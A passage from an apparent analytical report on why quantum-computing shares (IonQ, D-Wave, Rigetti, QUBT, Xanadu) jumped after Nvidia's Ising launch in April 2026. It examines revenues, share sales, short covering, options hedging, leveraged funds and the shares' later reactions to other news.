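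The forecast Benzinga cited, from S&P Global's 451 Research unit, was much higher, at nearly $9 billion already in 2026. If both forecasts covered the same market, revenue would grow about 260% in one year and then only about 5% a year until 2030, which would be very strange for a young industry.

The forecasts most likely differ because they define the market differently. Resonance's figure is for quantum computing, while 451 Research may have included sensors, secure communications, consulting or government programmes. Neither Nvidia's announcement nor Benzinga's article states what its figure covers, so this is a guess, and one of the forecasts could be wrong.

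Sales reported since then don't support the $9 billion forecast if it covers only quantum computing. IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum, another maker of trapped-ion computers, had combined revenue of $188.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Quantum Computing's Quarter* (Heffernan, 2026). At that rate, they would make $755 million a year, about 8% of $9 billion. The quarterly total includes $83.5 million from SkyWater, a chip foundry that IonQ bought at the end of July. Without SkyWater, the annual rate falls to about $420 million, less than 5% of the forecast. IBM and private companies also sell quantum computing, but it's hard to see how they could make up the remaining $8.5 billion.

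### Sales in 2026

| Company | First-quarter revenue | Third-quarter revenue | Third quarter compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | $64.7 million | $173.8 million | +336% |
| QUBT | $3.7 million | $9.5 million | about 25 times as much |
| D-Wave | $2.9 million | $4.5 million | +21% |
| Rigetti | – | $1.4 million | −28% |

IonQ's results give the best support for April's higher prices. The company beat first-quarter revenue forecasts by about 30%, according to Defiance ETFs' *Quantum's Commercialization Thesis Faces Its First Real Earnings-Season Stress Test*, but kept its forecast of a $310 million to $330 million adjusted loss for the year. In February it forecast 2026 revenue of $225 million to $245 million, and by November it had raised that forecast to between $505 million and $515 million.

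Much of that increase comes from SkyWater. If the foundry keeps selling at the rate of its first two months, it will contribute about $210 million of the year's total. The rest of IonQ would then contribute roughly $300 million, which is still more than 25% above the midpoint of the February range.

Moadel (2026), in *IonQ Surges 18% on Beat and Raised Guidance*, attributes the growth outside SkyWater to deployments of IonQ's Tempo computers and demand for its newer Superion 256. Nvidia plans to install a Superion 256 at its quantum research centre. That installation is the closest link between Nvidia and any of the companies' sales, but IonQ could have sold the computer without Ising.

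QUBT also grew mostly by buying other companies. Excluding the two acquisitions, its first-quarter revenue was about $0.2 million, roughly the same as in the previous quarter. In the second quarter it bought NHanced Semiconductors, which assembles and packages chips, and revenue rose to $5.6 million. Third-quarter revenue of $9.5 million beat analysts' estimate of $7.61 million, but the loss of $0.07 a share was larger than the $0.04 they had expected (Bannon, 2026, *Quantum Computing (NASDAQ:QUBT) Announces Earnings Results*). QUBT has become a supplier of lasers and chip services, a business separate from the quantum computing breakthrough that Ising was supposed to bring closer.

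The timing of D-Wave's orders is more informative than its revenue. Its bookings (the value of orders customers have signed) rose 611% to $37.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moadel's *D-Wave Quantum Falls 7% on Wider-Than-Expected Loss Despite Revenue Beat* (2026). But Schaeffer's Research's *Quantum Computing Stock Cools Off After Revenue Whiff* (2026) gives $33.4 million for the first quarter alone, which ended two weeks before Nvidia released Ising. That leaves only about $4 million of new orders for the next six months. D-Wave's largest order, the $20 million system for Florida Atlantic University, will mostly count as revenue in the fourth quarter.

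Rigetti's third-quarter revenue was $1.41 million, about 60% below expectations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rigetti Computing Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the shortfall to the timing of system deliveries and says the company's $20 million target for the year depends on an Indian government computing centre accepting its machine in the fourth quarter. One late delivery doesn't show that demand is weak, but Rigetti was still relying on single machines to reach $20 million, and it needed nearly $5 billion a year to justify its April share price under the assumptions above.

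The reasons given for all these changes are acquisitions, sales of whole machines and the timing of deliveries. QUBT's first-quarter announcement, published four weeks after the rally, mentions neither Ising nor Nvidia. There is no visible saving in costs either. D-Wave's operating expenses in the third quarter were 84% higher than a year earlier, partly because it bought Quantum Circuits, and Rigetti's operating loss grew from $20.6 million to $33.2 million as it spent more on research. A few weeks of engineers' time saved on calibration could easily be too small to notice in these totals. An improvement large enough to bring a company's main products forward by two years would be noticeable in sales or costs, though perhaps not after only six months.

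### New shares sold after the rally

A higher share price can help a company even if the reason for it is mistaken. Sherwood News' *Quantum companies stacking piles of cash capitalizing on booming stock prices* points out that a share price doesn't affect a company's daily operations unless the company sells new shares. If it does, a higher price raises more money per share, and spending that money on research can slightly improve the company's chances of building the machine investors expect.

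Xanadu moved first, disclosing plans in mid-May, a month after the rally, to raise up to $300 million by selling shares gradually. It soon agreed terms with the investment firm Yorkville Advisors. According to The Quantum Insider's *Xanadu Announces $300 Million Synthetic At-The-Market Program* (2026), the agreement lasts three years and lets Xanadu choose when to sell, depending on market conditions. The money would go to Xanadu, but what it raises per share depends on the price on the day of sale, so it benefits from April's rise only to the extent that the rise lasts.

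Xanadu's much larger filing of May 4 registered up to 293.6 million existing shares for resale, mostly from the merger that took the company public, and Xanadu receives nothing when their owners sell (Paul, 2026, *XNDU Stock Crashed 68%, But It's Not A New Offering*). The filing would therefore not pay for any research.

IonQ raised the most, $2 billion in a share sale that closed on October 16. Moadel's figures imply that its shares had traded at about $43 in early October. At that price, IonQ would need to issue 47 million shares to raise $2 billion, compared with 67 million at the pre-launch price of $29.76. The actual sale price was probably lower, since the shares were falling. There were also six months of other news between the Ising launch and the sale, so little of the benefit can be attributed to the April rally. In November IonQ issued another 32.2 million shares to buy the network-security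 company Elisity rather than to fund research. *IonQ posts record 3Q26 revenue of $173.8M, up 336%* (secwatch.observer, 2026) values those shares at $1.15 billion.

In May, D-Wave signed a letter of intent to issue $100 million of shares to the US Commerce Department in return for the same amount of funding under the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that supports American chip-making, according to Webull. The two sides later signed a final agreement, but the government pays as D-Wave reaches milestones and had paid nothing by the end of September. D-Wave's cash fell from $588.4 million in its May report to $503.4 million at the end of September, so it is unlikely to have sold many shares in the market after the rally.

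QUBT issued few shares at the higher price. Its share count rose by only about 2 million between April and November, and it used stock to pay part of the price of NHanced. It had little need for more cash, and selling new shares would have been an expensive way to raise it. Raising another $750 million at the April 17 price of $9.57 would have required 78 million new shares, more than twice as many as QUBT had sold for the same sum in late 2025.

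## How short covering, options and leveraged funds can enlarge a rise

Some buyers of quantum shares that week may have had no opinion about Ising. When a share jumps, some short sellers have to buy it back, dealers who have sold options on it buy more shares to limit their risk, and leveraged funds add to their holdings at the close. The jump also attracts individual investors. The April data show some short covering at D-Wave, but no lasting squeeze at the other companies. The leveraged funds on QUBT and D-Wave were too small to explain much of the rise. Trading in call options at least roughly doubled, so dealers' hedging could have added noticeably to demand, but dealers don't publish their positions. Buying by individual investors fits the pattern of the rally best, although most of the evidence for it is online chatter.

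### Short covering

Short sellers must eventually buy back the shares they borrowed, and a rising price can force them to do so early. A trader who shorted 1,000 QUBT shares at $7.27 on April 13 and deposited another $3,635 as collateral would have $10,905 in cash and owe 1,000 shares. If the broker required the cash to exceed the value of those shares by at least 30%, the trader would get a margin call once the price passed $8.39, and would then have to add money or buy back shares. QUBT opened above that price on Wednesday, April 15. In a short squeeze, many short sellers buy back at once, which pushes the price up and triggers more margin calls.

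The usual measure of this risk is days to cover, which is short interest divided by average daily trading volume. Equibles treats anything above 5 as a possible sign of a squeeze. At the end of March only QUBT was above that level.

| Company | Short interest, March 31 | April 15 | April 30 | Days to cover, March 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUBT | 57.2 million | 54.7 million | 59.6 million | 6.1 |
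| IonQ | 80.9 million | 84.0 million | – | 4.5 |
| D-Wave | 58.8 million | 52.0 million | 52.2 million | 2.8 |
| Rigetti | 49.2 million | 48.2 million | 50.4 million | 2.0 |

These are the official counts that brokers report to FINRA, the industry's regulator. Most come from Equibles, and the later ones for Rigetti come from Options Analysis Suite's *RGTI Short Interest*. IonQ's April 15 figure comes from *Quantum Computing Stock Pushes Aside Sales Jump, Outlook* (Horner, 2026). Horner doesn't date the count but describes it as 5.7% higher than two reports earlier, which matches the increase since Equibles' March 13 figure. Also, the April 30 counts weren't published until May 11, four days after Horner's article.

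The April 15 count includes trades only up to Tuesday, April 14, the day of the launch, because it records settled positions and American share trades settle one business day later. It therefore misses Wednesday, when prices and volumes rose most.

D-Wave's short interest fell by 6.8 million shares, or 11.5%, between the first two counts. If short sellers had bought all of those shares on Tuesday, they would have accounted for 16% of that day's volume. QUBT's short interest fell by 2.5 million shares, which would have been 11% of its volume. Short covering probably made up a smaller share of Tuesday's trading than these percentages suggest, because the counts are ten sessions apart and the whole market was rallying for most of that time. IonQ's short interest rose by about 3 million shares, even though it had the largest two-day rise of the four.

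Between the mid-April count and April 30, short interest rose 8.9% at QUBT and 4.5% at Rigetti, and barely changed at D-Wave. Across the New York Stock Exchange, it rose 1.7% over the same period (NYSE, 2026). A squeeze that drove short sellers out should have lowered short interest, but only D-Wave's was clearly lower at the end of April than at the start. Many short positions remained open in late May, when Benzinga's *Quantum Computing Stocks Short Interest Jumps Amid Valuation Concerns* (2026) reported short interest of 30% for QUBT and 24% for IonQ. Both shares had by then more than doubled from their March lows.

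A brief squeeze on Wednesday is still possible because the data cover only two days a month, as Charles Schwab's *The Short Interest Monitor Explained* notes. If short sellers bought back 5 million QUBT shares on Wednesday, others would have had to short about 10 million over the next two weeks to produce the April 30 figure. That could have happened, since more than 140 million QUBT shares were traded between April 16 and April 24 alone, and the higher price would have given new short sellers a reason to bet against the stock.

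QUBT and Rigetti shares normally move almost together. QUBT had three times Rigetti's days to cover but rose only 3 percentage points more over the two days. That gap would probably have been wider if forced buying had been a major cause of the rise.

### Call options

A call option gives its holder the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. The seller is often a dealer who makes money from the difference between buying and selling prices and doesn't want to bet on the share. To offset the risk, the dealer buys some of the shares. The number depends on the option's delta, which is roughly how many cents the option gains per share when the share price rises by a dollar. In the standard Black–Scholes model, ignoring interest,

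delta = N(*d*), with *d* = (ln(*S*/*K*) + *σ*²*T*/2) / (*σ*√*T*)

where *S* is the share price, *K* the strike price, *σ* the share's annual volatility, *T* the time left in years and N the cumulative normal distribution. Delta rises towards 1 as the share price climbs past the strike price.

The most active IonQ contract on Wednesday was the April call with a strike price of $40, according to *Are Quantum Stocks Back?* (Martin, 2026). It expired that Friday. Suppose a dealer had sold 1,000 of these calls, covering 100,000 shares, and volatility was 100% a year. At Tuesday's close of $35.77, the delta was about 0.17, so the dealer needed about 17,000 shares to hedge. At Wednesday's close of $43.25, the delta was about 0.82, so the dealer needed about 82,000. The dealer would have had to buy about 65,000 shares that day, while the price was already rising.

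Call volumes were far above normal. The figures come from MarketBeat's *Stock Traders Purchase High Volume of Call Options on Quantum Computing* for QUBT, *IonQ Sees Unusually High Options Volume* for IonQ on Tuesday, and *Traders Purchase Large Volume of D-Wave Quantum Call Options* (2026) for D-Wave. IonQ's Wednesday figure is from Martin, who counted only up to mid-afternoon and called it six times the usual amount. The last two columns assume that dealers sold all these calls, at an average delta of 0.5.

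| Company and day | Calls traded | Typical day | Shares dealers would buy | Part of that day's share volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUBT, April 14 | 62,612 | 27,382 | 3.1 million | 13% |
| IonQ, April 14 | 122,385 | 58,223 | 6.1 million | at most 14% |
| IonQ, April 15 | 189,000 | – | 9.5 million | 11% |
| D-Wave, April 15 | 109,771 | 56,624 | 5.5 million | 6% |

Net buying equal to a tenth of the day's volume could move a price considerably, but the actual net buying was probably much smaller. MarketBeat writes that investors "bought" these calls, but every contract also has a seller, and many of the sellers would have been other investors closing earlier positions or earning income on shares they owned. When investors sell calls to dealers, the dealers hedge by selling shares as the price rises, rather than buying them.

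Dealers' positioning before the launch is unclear, even for IonQ. Options Analysis Suite's *IONQ Options History* estimates their net gamma, a measure of how their share holdings must change as the price moves. By the usual convention, dealers' hedging amplifies price moves when net gamma is negative and dampens them when it is positive. The estimate went from negative on April 1 to positive on April 2, so it is weak evidence of what dealers did two weeks later.

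Martin found that Rigetti's most popular options contracts on Wednesday, by contrast, were newly bought puts, which gain value when the share falls. A dealer who sells a put hedges by selling shares, so this trading would have held down Rigetti's share price at first. That could be why Rigetti rose the least of the four, but there are several other possible explanations.

Opening prices are more informative because options on individual shares trade only during the regular session, so new option orders can't have caused gains made before it opens. Between Tuesday's close and Wednesday's open, QUBT rose about 5%, Rigetti 6%, IonQ 7% and D-Wave 9%. These overnight gains made up between a third and a half of each share's rise from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's.

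Options explain a rally around the turn of the year better than they explain April's. Sherwood News' *Quantum computing stocks soar on bullish options activity* reports that D-Wave published a minor announcement at 7 a.m. about an executive's talk at a trade show, with little effect on the share price. D-Wave and its peers rose sharply only when the regular session began and option trading surged. In April, the news was bigger and prices moved before the options market opened, though hedging could still have added to the gains later on Wednesday.

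### Leveraged and inverse funds

A leveraged fund aims to return a fixed multiple of a share's move each day. A fund with assets *A* and leverage *L* starts the day with exposure of *A* × *L*. After the share returns *r*:

1. The fund's assets become *A*(1 + *Lr*), so it needs exposure of *AL*(1 + *Lr*) for the next day.
2. Its existing exposure has grown only to *AL*(1 + *r*).
3. It must make up the difference, *AL*(*L* − 1)*r*, around the close.

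*L*(*L* − 1) is 2 for a 2x fund and 6 for a −2x fund, which bets against the share. Both have to buy after a rise, and the inverse fund buys three times as much for the same assets. When QUBT rose 15.9% on Wednesday, a 2x fund with $100 million would have had to buy about $32 million of exposure, and a −2x fund of the same size about $95 million.

The 2x fund on QUBT, the Tradr 2X Long QUBT Daily ETF, was small. Trackinsight put its assets at €11 million on April 7, while YCharts listed $18.9 million at about the same time. Investors had put a net $127 million into the fund over a year, so most of their money was gone. According to ETF Database's *QUBX insight report*, the fund gets its exposure mainly through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays it the share's return. The bank, rather than the fund, usually buys the shares, as a hedge.

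The higher figure, plus the fund's gains on Monday and Tuesday, puts its assets at about $25 million before Wednesday's session. By the close it needed about $7.8 million more exposure, equivalent to 830,000 shares, or 1.9% of the day's volume. If a tenth of the day's trading took place around the close, the fund's order would have been nearly a fifth of that trading. The purchase could have nudged the closing price, but it can't explain a rise that was well under way that morning.

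The leveraged D-Wave funds were no more important. Stock Analysis' *Tradr 2X Long QBTS Daily ETF (QBTX)* lists 5.47 million fund shares at $11.24 on April 28, or about $61 million. If the fund had the same assets on April 15, it would have had to buy $28 million of exposure, about 1.4% of D-Wave's turnover. The −2x D-Wave fund held $3.67 million in mid-July, according to Pensions & Investments' *QBTZ*. It may have been several times larger before April's losses, but it would have needed about $75 million in assets for its buying to reach 5% of turnover on April 15.

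IonQ's turnover that Wednesday was about $3.7 billion. Leveraged funds would have needed roughly $880 million in assets in 2x products, or $290 million in −2x ones, to account for a tenth of it. The −2x IonQ fund's volume averaged 14 million shares a day in the second half of April, according to Options Analysis Suite's *IONZ Short Interest*. But high volume doesn't mean the fund had to buy much, because the amount it must buy depends on its assets, and a small fund's shares can change hands many times a day.

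Benzinga's *These Quantum ETFs Flip As Nvidia's AI Catalyst Triggers Rally* (2026) reports that the −2x funds on D-Wave, IonQ and Rigetti lost 70%, 72% and 52% in a week, and compares the episode to violent short squeezes. The funds' design implies losses of about this size. D-Wave's gains of 15.8% and 22.6% on Tuesday and Wednesday alone would have cut a −2x fund to 0.684 × 0.548, or 37%, of its starting value. These figures show that people who had bet against the shares lost money, but not how much forced buying their losses caused.

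### Attention

The finance professors Brad Barber and Terrance Odean showed in 2008 that individual investors tend to be net buyers of shares that are in the news, trade unusually heavily or have just moved sharply. They argue that buyers have thousands of shares to choose from and consider mainly those that have caught their eye, whereas most individuals sell only shares they already own. In a later study of users of the trading app Robinhood, they and two colleagues found that the shares users bought most heavily each day did about 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days.

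Quantum shares met all three of Barber and Odean's conditions by Tuesday's close. On Wednesday, Suresh reported that Stocktwits, a social network for traders, had recorded "extremely high" message volumes for IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti, QUBT and Xanadu. 24/7 Wall St.'s *IonQ Surges 10%, D-Wave Jumps 9%, Rigetti Climbs 7%* (2026) found quantum computing at the top of the trending themes on Reddit's main forum about shares. Both observations came after Tuesday's jump, so the rise may have caused the chatter, and the chatter may also have contributed to Wednesday's gains. Message volumes also don't measure how many shares the posters bought.

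Ownership figures don't establish who was buying either. MarketBeat puts institutional ownership of QUBT at only 4.26%, compared with about 42% for D-Wave and 41% for IonQ, which would mean that individuals and insiders own almost all of QUBT. But the new shares that institutions bought from QUBT in late 2025 alone make up 16% of the company, so MarketBeat's figure is out of date unless those buyers had sold nearly everything by April.

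Attention would explain why buyers didn't favour the companies best suited to Ising, and why Wednesday's gains were larger than Tuesday's. Prices then fell, roughly in line with the Robinhood research. Between April 15 and April 24, QUBT fell 5%, D-Wave 11% and Rigetti 13%, while the Nasdaq rose 3%. However, professional investors buying the whole sector could have produced the same pattern, so we can only infer that individuals led the buying.

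### Xanadu's small float

All of these channels have more effect on a share with a small float, because fewer shares are available to fill the same order. Trading volume gives an idea of the differences. On April 13, before the launch, about $7 million of Xanadu's shares changed hands, compared with $52 million of QUBT's and $239 million of D-Wave's. A $5 million order would have equaled about 70% of that day's trading in Xanadu, 10% in QUBT and 2% in D-Wave.

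Most of Xanadu's shares were probably outside the float in April. The company registered shares from its merger for resale only in May, and holders usually can't sell such shares freely until they are registered. Holders who might have sold at $25 or $30 therefore couldn't, and buyers had to bid the price up until the few who could sell were willing to.

Xanadu had listed so recently that it probably did not yet have large short positions, an active options market or leveraged funds. If so, the share that rose the most had the least forced buying, and it most likely rose because many investors chose to buy at once when very few shares were available to trade.

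## How the same shares reacted to other news from 2025 to late 2026

The two-day rise of April 2026 was large for these shares but not unique. In May, reports of US government awards lifted Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT) by almost exactly as much, although it was not among the reported recipients. After Nvidia's main quantum announcements of 2025, the shares fell twice, rose once and barely moved once. By November 4, 2026, QUBT, IonQ, D-Wave and Rigetti all traded below their April 13 closes. The April gain took about six months to disappear, however, so its loss is weak evidence that the April buyers were wrong.

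The table gives two-day returns, measured, like April's, from the last close before the news to the close of the second session in which the shares could react to it. A dash means no figure is given.

| News | Closes compared | Quantum shares | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia launches NVQLink | October 27 to 29, 2025 | QUBT −1.7%, IonQ −2.7% | Nasdaq +1.4% |
| Nvidia launches Ising | April 13 to 15, 2026 | IonQ +45.3%, D-Wave +42.0%, QUBT +29.3%, Rigetti +26.3% | Nasdaq +3.6% |
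| IonQ's first-quarter results | May 6 to 8 | IonQ −6.3%, QUBT −8.2% | – |
| QUBT's first-quarter results | May 11 to 13 | QUBT +8.3%, IonQ −2.9% | – |
| Reports of government awards | May 20 to 22 | Rigetti +56.5%, QUBT +28.8% | S&P 500 about +0.3% (May 14 to 26) |
| IonQ's third-quarter results | November 4 to 6 | IonQ about +10% | S&P 500 about −4% |
| Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia | November 20 to 24 (midday) | Rigetti about +9%, IonQ +8%, D-Wave +5% | Nasdaq about +4.5% |

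The May closes for QUBT and Rigetti come from Investing.com's *QUBT Historical Data* and *Rigetti Computing Inc (RGTI)*, and IonQ's come from Twelve Data. The S&P 500 figures are estimates based on two Equibles pages, *QUBT · Quantum Computing Inc* and *IONQ · IonQ, Inc*. Each page lists the share's returns beside those of a fund that tracks the index, and comparing the two pages gives the fund's return between certain dates. The November 4 to 6 row starts a day early, because IonQ published its results on the evening of November 5.

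### Nvidia's statements in 2025

On January 7, 2025, Huang told financial analysts that 15 years would be an early estimate for very useful quantum computers and 30 years a late one. The next day Rigetti fell about 45%, QUBT 43%, IonQ 39% and D-Wave 36%, while the Nasdaq hardly moved. Even over a single day, this was a stronger reaction than the one in April 2026. The shares had multiplied in price in the last weeks of 2024, which left room for a large fall.

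This reaction is also easier to explain than April's because Huang gave a timeline. In the single-payoff model, at a discount rate of 15%, falls of 36% to 45% imply that investors expected the payoff three to four years later than before. That is a plausible response to an estimate of "15 to 30 years" from the head of the company whose processors many of these machines will need.

Huang was friendlier toward the industry on March 20, 2025, when Nvidia held a "Quantum Day" at its developer conference. He invited executives from IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti and other companies onto the stage and joked that he had asked them there to explain why he was wrong. D-Wave's shares still fell about 18% that day, and IonQ's and Rigetti's fell about 9% each, while the Nasdaq fell 0.3%. Investors may have hoped for a larger announcement.

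In Paris on June 11, 2025, Huang said that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point. QUBT rose about 25% that day and Rigetti about 11%, while the Nasdaq fell 0.5%. This was the most similar of the four events to the April 2026 rally, and QUBT again rose sharply on a remark that had little to do with its products.

NVQLink, which Nvidia launched on October 28, 2025, is the best comparison for Ising as a product. It connects quantum processors to Nvidia's GPUs quickly enough for the GPUs to help with error correction, and Nvidia listed IonQ and Rigetti among its supporters. Judging by their Mexico City listings, shares in Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT) and IonQ fell slightly around the launch, while the market rose. Between October 27 and October 29, QUBT went from 290.02 pesos to 285.00 (Stock Analysis, *Quantum Computing Inc. (BMV:QUBT)*) and IonQ from 1,156 to 1,125 (Stock Analysis,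 *IonQ, Inc. (BMV:IONQ)*).

These prices are approximate, because investors traded only 1,682 IonQ shares in Mexico City on October 29 and the exchange rate adds a little noise. They could well be off by a few percentage points, but not by enough to hide a rise like April's.

Nvidia made a substantial quantum product announcement in October 2025, when it introduced NVQLink and named IonQ, but IonQ's price barely changed. After Nvidia announced Ising six months later, IonQ rose 45%. The products alone could explain the difference only if Ising were far more valuable to IonQ than NVQLink, and nothing in the tests of Ising suggests that. The circumstances differed more than the products did. In October the shares cost roughly twice what they did on April 13, and they had started to fall. By April they had been falling for six months, and investors across the market were returning to technology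 shares that had fallen sharply.

### The results and awards of May 2026

QUBT published its first-quarter results on May 11. The next day its shares rose 15.7% to $11.78, after reaching $14.45, 42% above the previous close. That day 141 million shares traded, equal to 63% of all the company's shares and more than three times the volume on the busiest day of the April rally. The price fell 6.4% on May 13, which left a two-day return of 8.3%. By May 18 it was down to $9.72, below its May 11 close.

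QUBT lost its whole gain in four sessions, falling 17.5% between May 12 and May 18. Part of the drop reflected a wider decline in the sector, as IonQ and Rigetti fell about 12% and 13% over the same period. Investors may also have needed a day or two to notice that most of the revenue in QUBT's results came from companies it had bought.

IonQ's shares fell 9.3% on May 7, even though the company had reported revenue well above forecasts the previous evening. They then rose 15.5% on May 11, more than making up the loss.

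The shares moved more on May 21, when reports put planned federal awards to quantum companies under the CHIPS and Science Act at roughly $2 billion. Benzinga's *Quantum Computing (QUBT) Stock Is Trending Overnight* (2026) lists $1 billion for IBM, $375 million for the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, and $100 million each for D-Wave, Rigetti and Infleqtion. Rigetti rose 30.6% that day and 19.9% the next, and QUBT rose 19.4% and 7.9%.

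QUBT returned 28.8% over the two days, close to its 29.3% in April, and again the company had no direct part in the news. The market probably contributed less this time. The S&P 500 rose only about 0.3% between May 14 and May 26, a period that includes both days. Even if the index rose 2% on those two days, a beta of 3 would account for only 6 points of QUBT's gain.

The awards do not justify rises of this size on their own. Rigetti's market capitalisation grew by roughly $3 billion in two days after a report of a $100 million award. The government also receives shares in return, and Rigetti's deal diluted its shareholders immediately, according to *Rigetti vs D-Wave* (Thoelcke, 2026). QUBT gained about $617 million in market value from awards to other companies. Federal backing might make later contracts more likely for every company in the field, including QUBT, but the government had just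 chosen three of its small competitors and passed it over.

In April, QUBT rose slightly more than Rigetti, although it had much less to gain from Ising. In May, after the reports of the awards, which named Rigetti but not QUBT, Rigetti's two-day return was 27.7 percentage points higher than QUBT's. Investors in these shares can tell companies apart when the news lists names and amounts.

### Gains and losses without company news

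Several of the sector's moves that summer had no obvious cause. The shares rallied on June 15, then IonQ, Rigetti, D-Wave and QUBT fell 5% to 7% on June 16. *IonQ, Rigetti, D-Wave, and Quantum Computing Inc. All Fall 5% to 7%* (Moadel, 2026) found no company news behind the fall. Rigetti was at $21.17 at midday on June 16, 1% above its close on June 12, so two days of sharp moves had almost cancelled out.

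Much the same happened in August. The shares lost 5% to 6% on August 18, which *Quantum Stocks Fall Tuesday as Rates Force Rotation* (Bleeker, 2026) attributes to rising bond yields and weaker enthusiasm for AI. *Quantum Computing Stocks Sink In Broad Sector Selloff With No Company-Specific Catalyst* (Scott, 2026) reports that Rigetti was down 7% at midday on August 20 without company news. The sector rose 7% to 10% the next day, also without company news. Combining Rigetti's midday loss with the sector's gain gives a net change of roughly −0.5% to 2%.

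Headlines about one day's rise are therefore a poor way to judge how much investors respond to news. Journalists also write more about shares on days when prices move, so any list of news drawn from market reports will leave out announcements like NVQLink and make these shares look more responsive than they are.

In September IonQ announced its own decoder and a research centre with Nvidia. Moadel (2026), in *IonQ Rises 4% as Post-Breakthrough Buying Continues*, reported that around midday on September 24 IonQ's shares were up 4% at $44.08, with D-Wave up 3%, Rigetti up 2% and the S&P 500 nearly flat. The sector had already been recovering for some days, so the full response was probably larger than 4%. Even so, IonQ's own decoder oddly lifted its shares by only a few percent a day, when a free one from Nvidia had accompanied a 45% rise. If investors had bought in April because they valued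 better decoding, they should have reacted more strongly in September.

News about one company sometimes moved the others' shares too, but not always. After IonQ's third-quarter results, IonQ and Rigetti were both up 18% at midday on November 6 and D-Wave was up 16%, while the Nasdaq 100 was up 1.6% (Moadel). Rigetti and D-Wave had not yet published their own results, which turned out to be much weaker. On November 10, D-Wave was down 7% after its own results, but Rigetti was down only 3% and IonQ hardly at all (Moadel).

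Two days later, quantum shares fell after Rigetti's chief executive conceded that quantum computing could not yet prove a return on investment. Huang's remark about timing had hit the sector in a similar way in January 2025. At midday on November 12, Rigetti was down 5%, D-Wave 5% and IonQ 8%, while the S&P 500 was up 0.2%, according to *Rigetti Falls 5% After CEO Admits Quantum Can't Yet Prove ROI* (Moadel, 2026). IonQ fell furthest, although its own chief executive had made no such remark. Inflation figures that morning were also worse than investors had hoped, which tends to hurt companies whose profits are far off, so the remark may explain only part of the fall.

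### The AI share sell-off of November 2026

Most of the losses in quantum shares in November reflected a wider market decline rather than news about quantum computing. The S&P 500 fell for seven sessions in a row, to more than 10% below its October record, and Nvidia lost nearly 23% in the last week of that run, according to AP's *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Prior (2026) reports in *Quantum Sector Rout Spares Nobody* that IonQ fell 8% on November 16 and attributes the loss to general weakness in technology shares.

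On Monday, November 23, Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive, 11 days after he resigned (Morningstar, *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia*, 2026). Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 6.5%, according to Xinhua (*U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade*, 2026). Rigetti gained about 17%, D-Wave 15% and IonQ 14%. By early afternoon the next day, D-Wave had fallen 9%, Rigetti and QUBT 7% each, and IonQ 5% (Moadel, *D-Wave Declines 9% as Quantum Stocks Reverse Monday's Surge*, 2026).

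On Monday, November 23, the shares gained between 2.1 and 2.6 times as much as the Nasdaq. That is close to QUBT's estimated beta of 2.04 and a little below the published 2.81 for IonQ, so the market's rise accounts for nearly all of the gains. Neither beta was estimated using that day, so it also provides a rough independent check on the April rally. If the shares had responded to the market in April as they did on November 23, the Nasdaq's 3.6% rise would have lifted them by 8% to 9%. That would leave about 20 percentage points of QUBT's two-day rise unexplained, and more than 35 of IonQ's. The check is imperfect because news about Nvidia drove the market on November 23 and might also have affected these shares directly.

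### What was left of the April gain

| Company | April 13 | April 15 | September 24 (midday) | November 4 | Latest price | Latest compared with April 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | $29.76 | $43.25 | $44.08 | $29.54 | $28.88 (November 13) | −3.0% |
| QUBT | $7.27 | $9.40 | – | $6.43 | $6.43 (November 4) | −11.6% |
| Rigetti | $15.13 | $19.11 | $16.28 | $11.21 | $9.57 (December 2) | −36.7% |
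| D-Wave | $14.65 | $20.81 | $17.23 | $10.38 | $8.51 (December 2) | −41.9% |

The November 4 prices come from Investing.com's QUBT page, which also lists prices for the other three shares, and the December prices come from Thoelcke. The Nasdaq Composite was at 24,090 after its rebound on November 23, or 3.9% above its April 13 close.

By November 4, shares in all four companies had lost their entire April gain, the last of it in October and early November. IonQ was only 22 cents below its pre-launch price. In late September, IonQ had still held all of its two-day rise, D-Wave about 40% and Rigetti about 30%. QUBT still held about a sixth of its rise on October 7, when it was at roughly $7.60, based on the returns listed on Equibles.

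In the six weeks from September 24, IonQ lost 33%, Rigetti 31% and D-Wave 40%. The AI sell-off can't have caused these losses, because the S&P 500 set its record in October and had lost only 1.3% over the 20 sessions to November 4. IonQ's price fell from about $43 to about $31 in early October while it was selling $2 billion of new shares. But Rigetti and D-Wave lost about as much without such a sale, so investors had probably turned against the whole sector. The AI sell-off then pushed D-Wave and Rigetti down further.

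D-Wave fell 18% between November 4 and December 2, and Rigetti fell 15%. Similar falls would put IonQ near $25 and QUBT between $5 and $6 in early December, but these are only rough estimates. Both could easily have done better, because IonQ had better results than D-Wave or Rigetti, and QUBT held more than $5 a share in cash and investments.

Xanadu's shares lost most of their gains much sooner. An article by Paul about the May 4 resale filing reported a 68% crash in its headline. If that is measured from the April high of $42.44, the shares had fallen to about $13.60, still well above their pre-launch price of about $8.80.

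Although QUBT had fallen, analysts' average price target in early November was $18.67, slightly higher than in April and nearly three times the share price. Short sellers had meanwhile increased their positions from 54.7 million shares in mid-April to 70.0 million, according to Equibles. An investor who sold QUBT short at the April 15 close and held the position until November 4 made 32% before borrowing costs, but had to endure a rise of more than 50% in May. The price kept falling even though days to cover had reached 9.5, far above the level usually taken as a warning of a short squeeze.

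D-Wave's latest price also followed a rally. The share rose 28%, from $6.67 on November 24 to $8.51 on December 2, while the Nasdaq 100 gained roughly 4%. The rise was two thirds as large as D-Wave's two-day gain in April, but the share was still down 67.5% for the year.

### Slow falls and quick reversals

The price on April 15 could only reflect what investors knew that day, so the November prices don't show that the April buyers made a mistake. Over the next six months, investors learned about higher bond yields, new share sales and two more quarters of results, any of which could have lowered a price that had been reasonable in the spring.

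QUBT's ordinary swings make the point in numbers. Equibles puts its volatility at 88% a year. There were 141 sessions between April 15 and November 4, so if daily moves are independent, the standard deviation over that stretch is

88% × √(141/252) ≈ 66%

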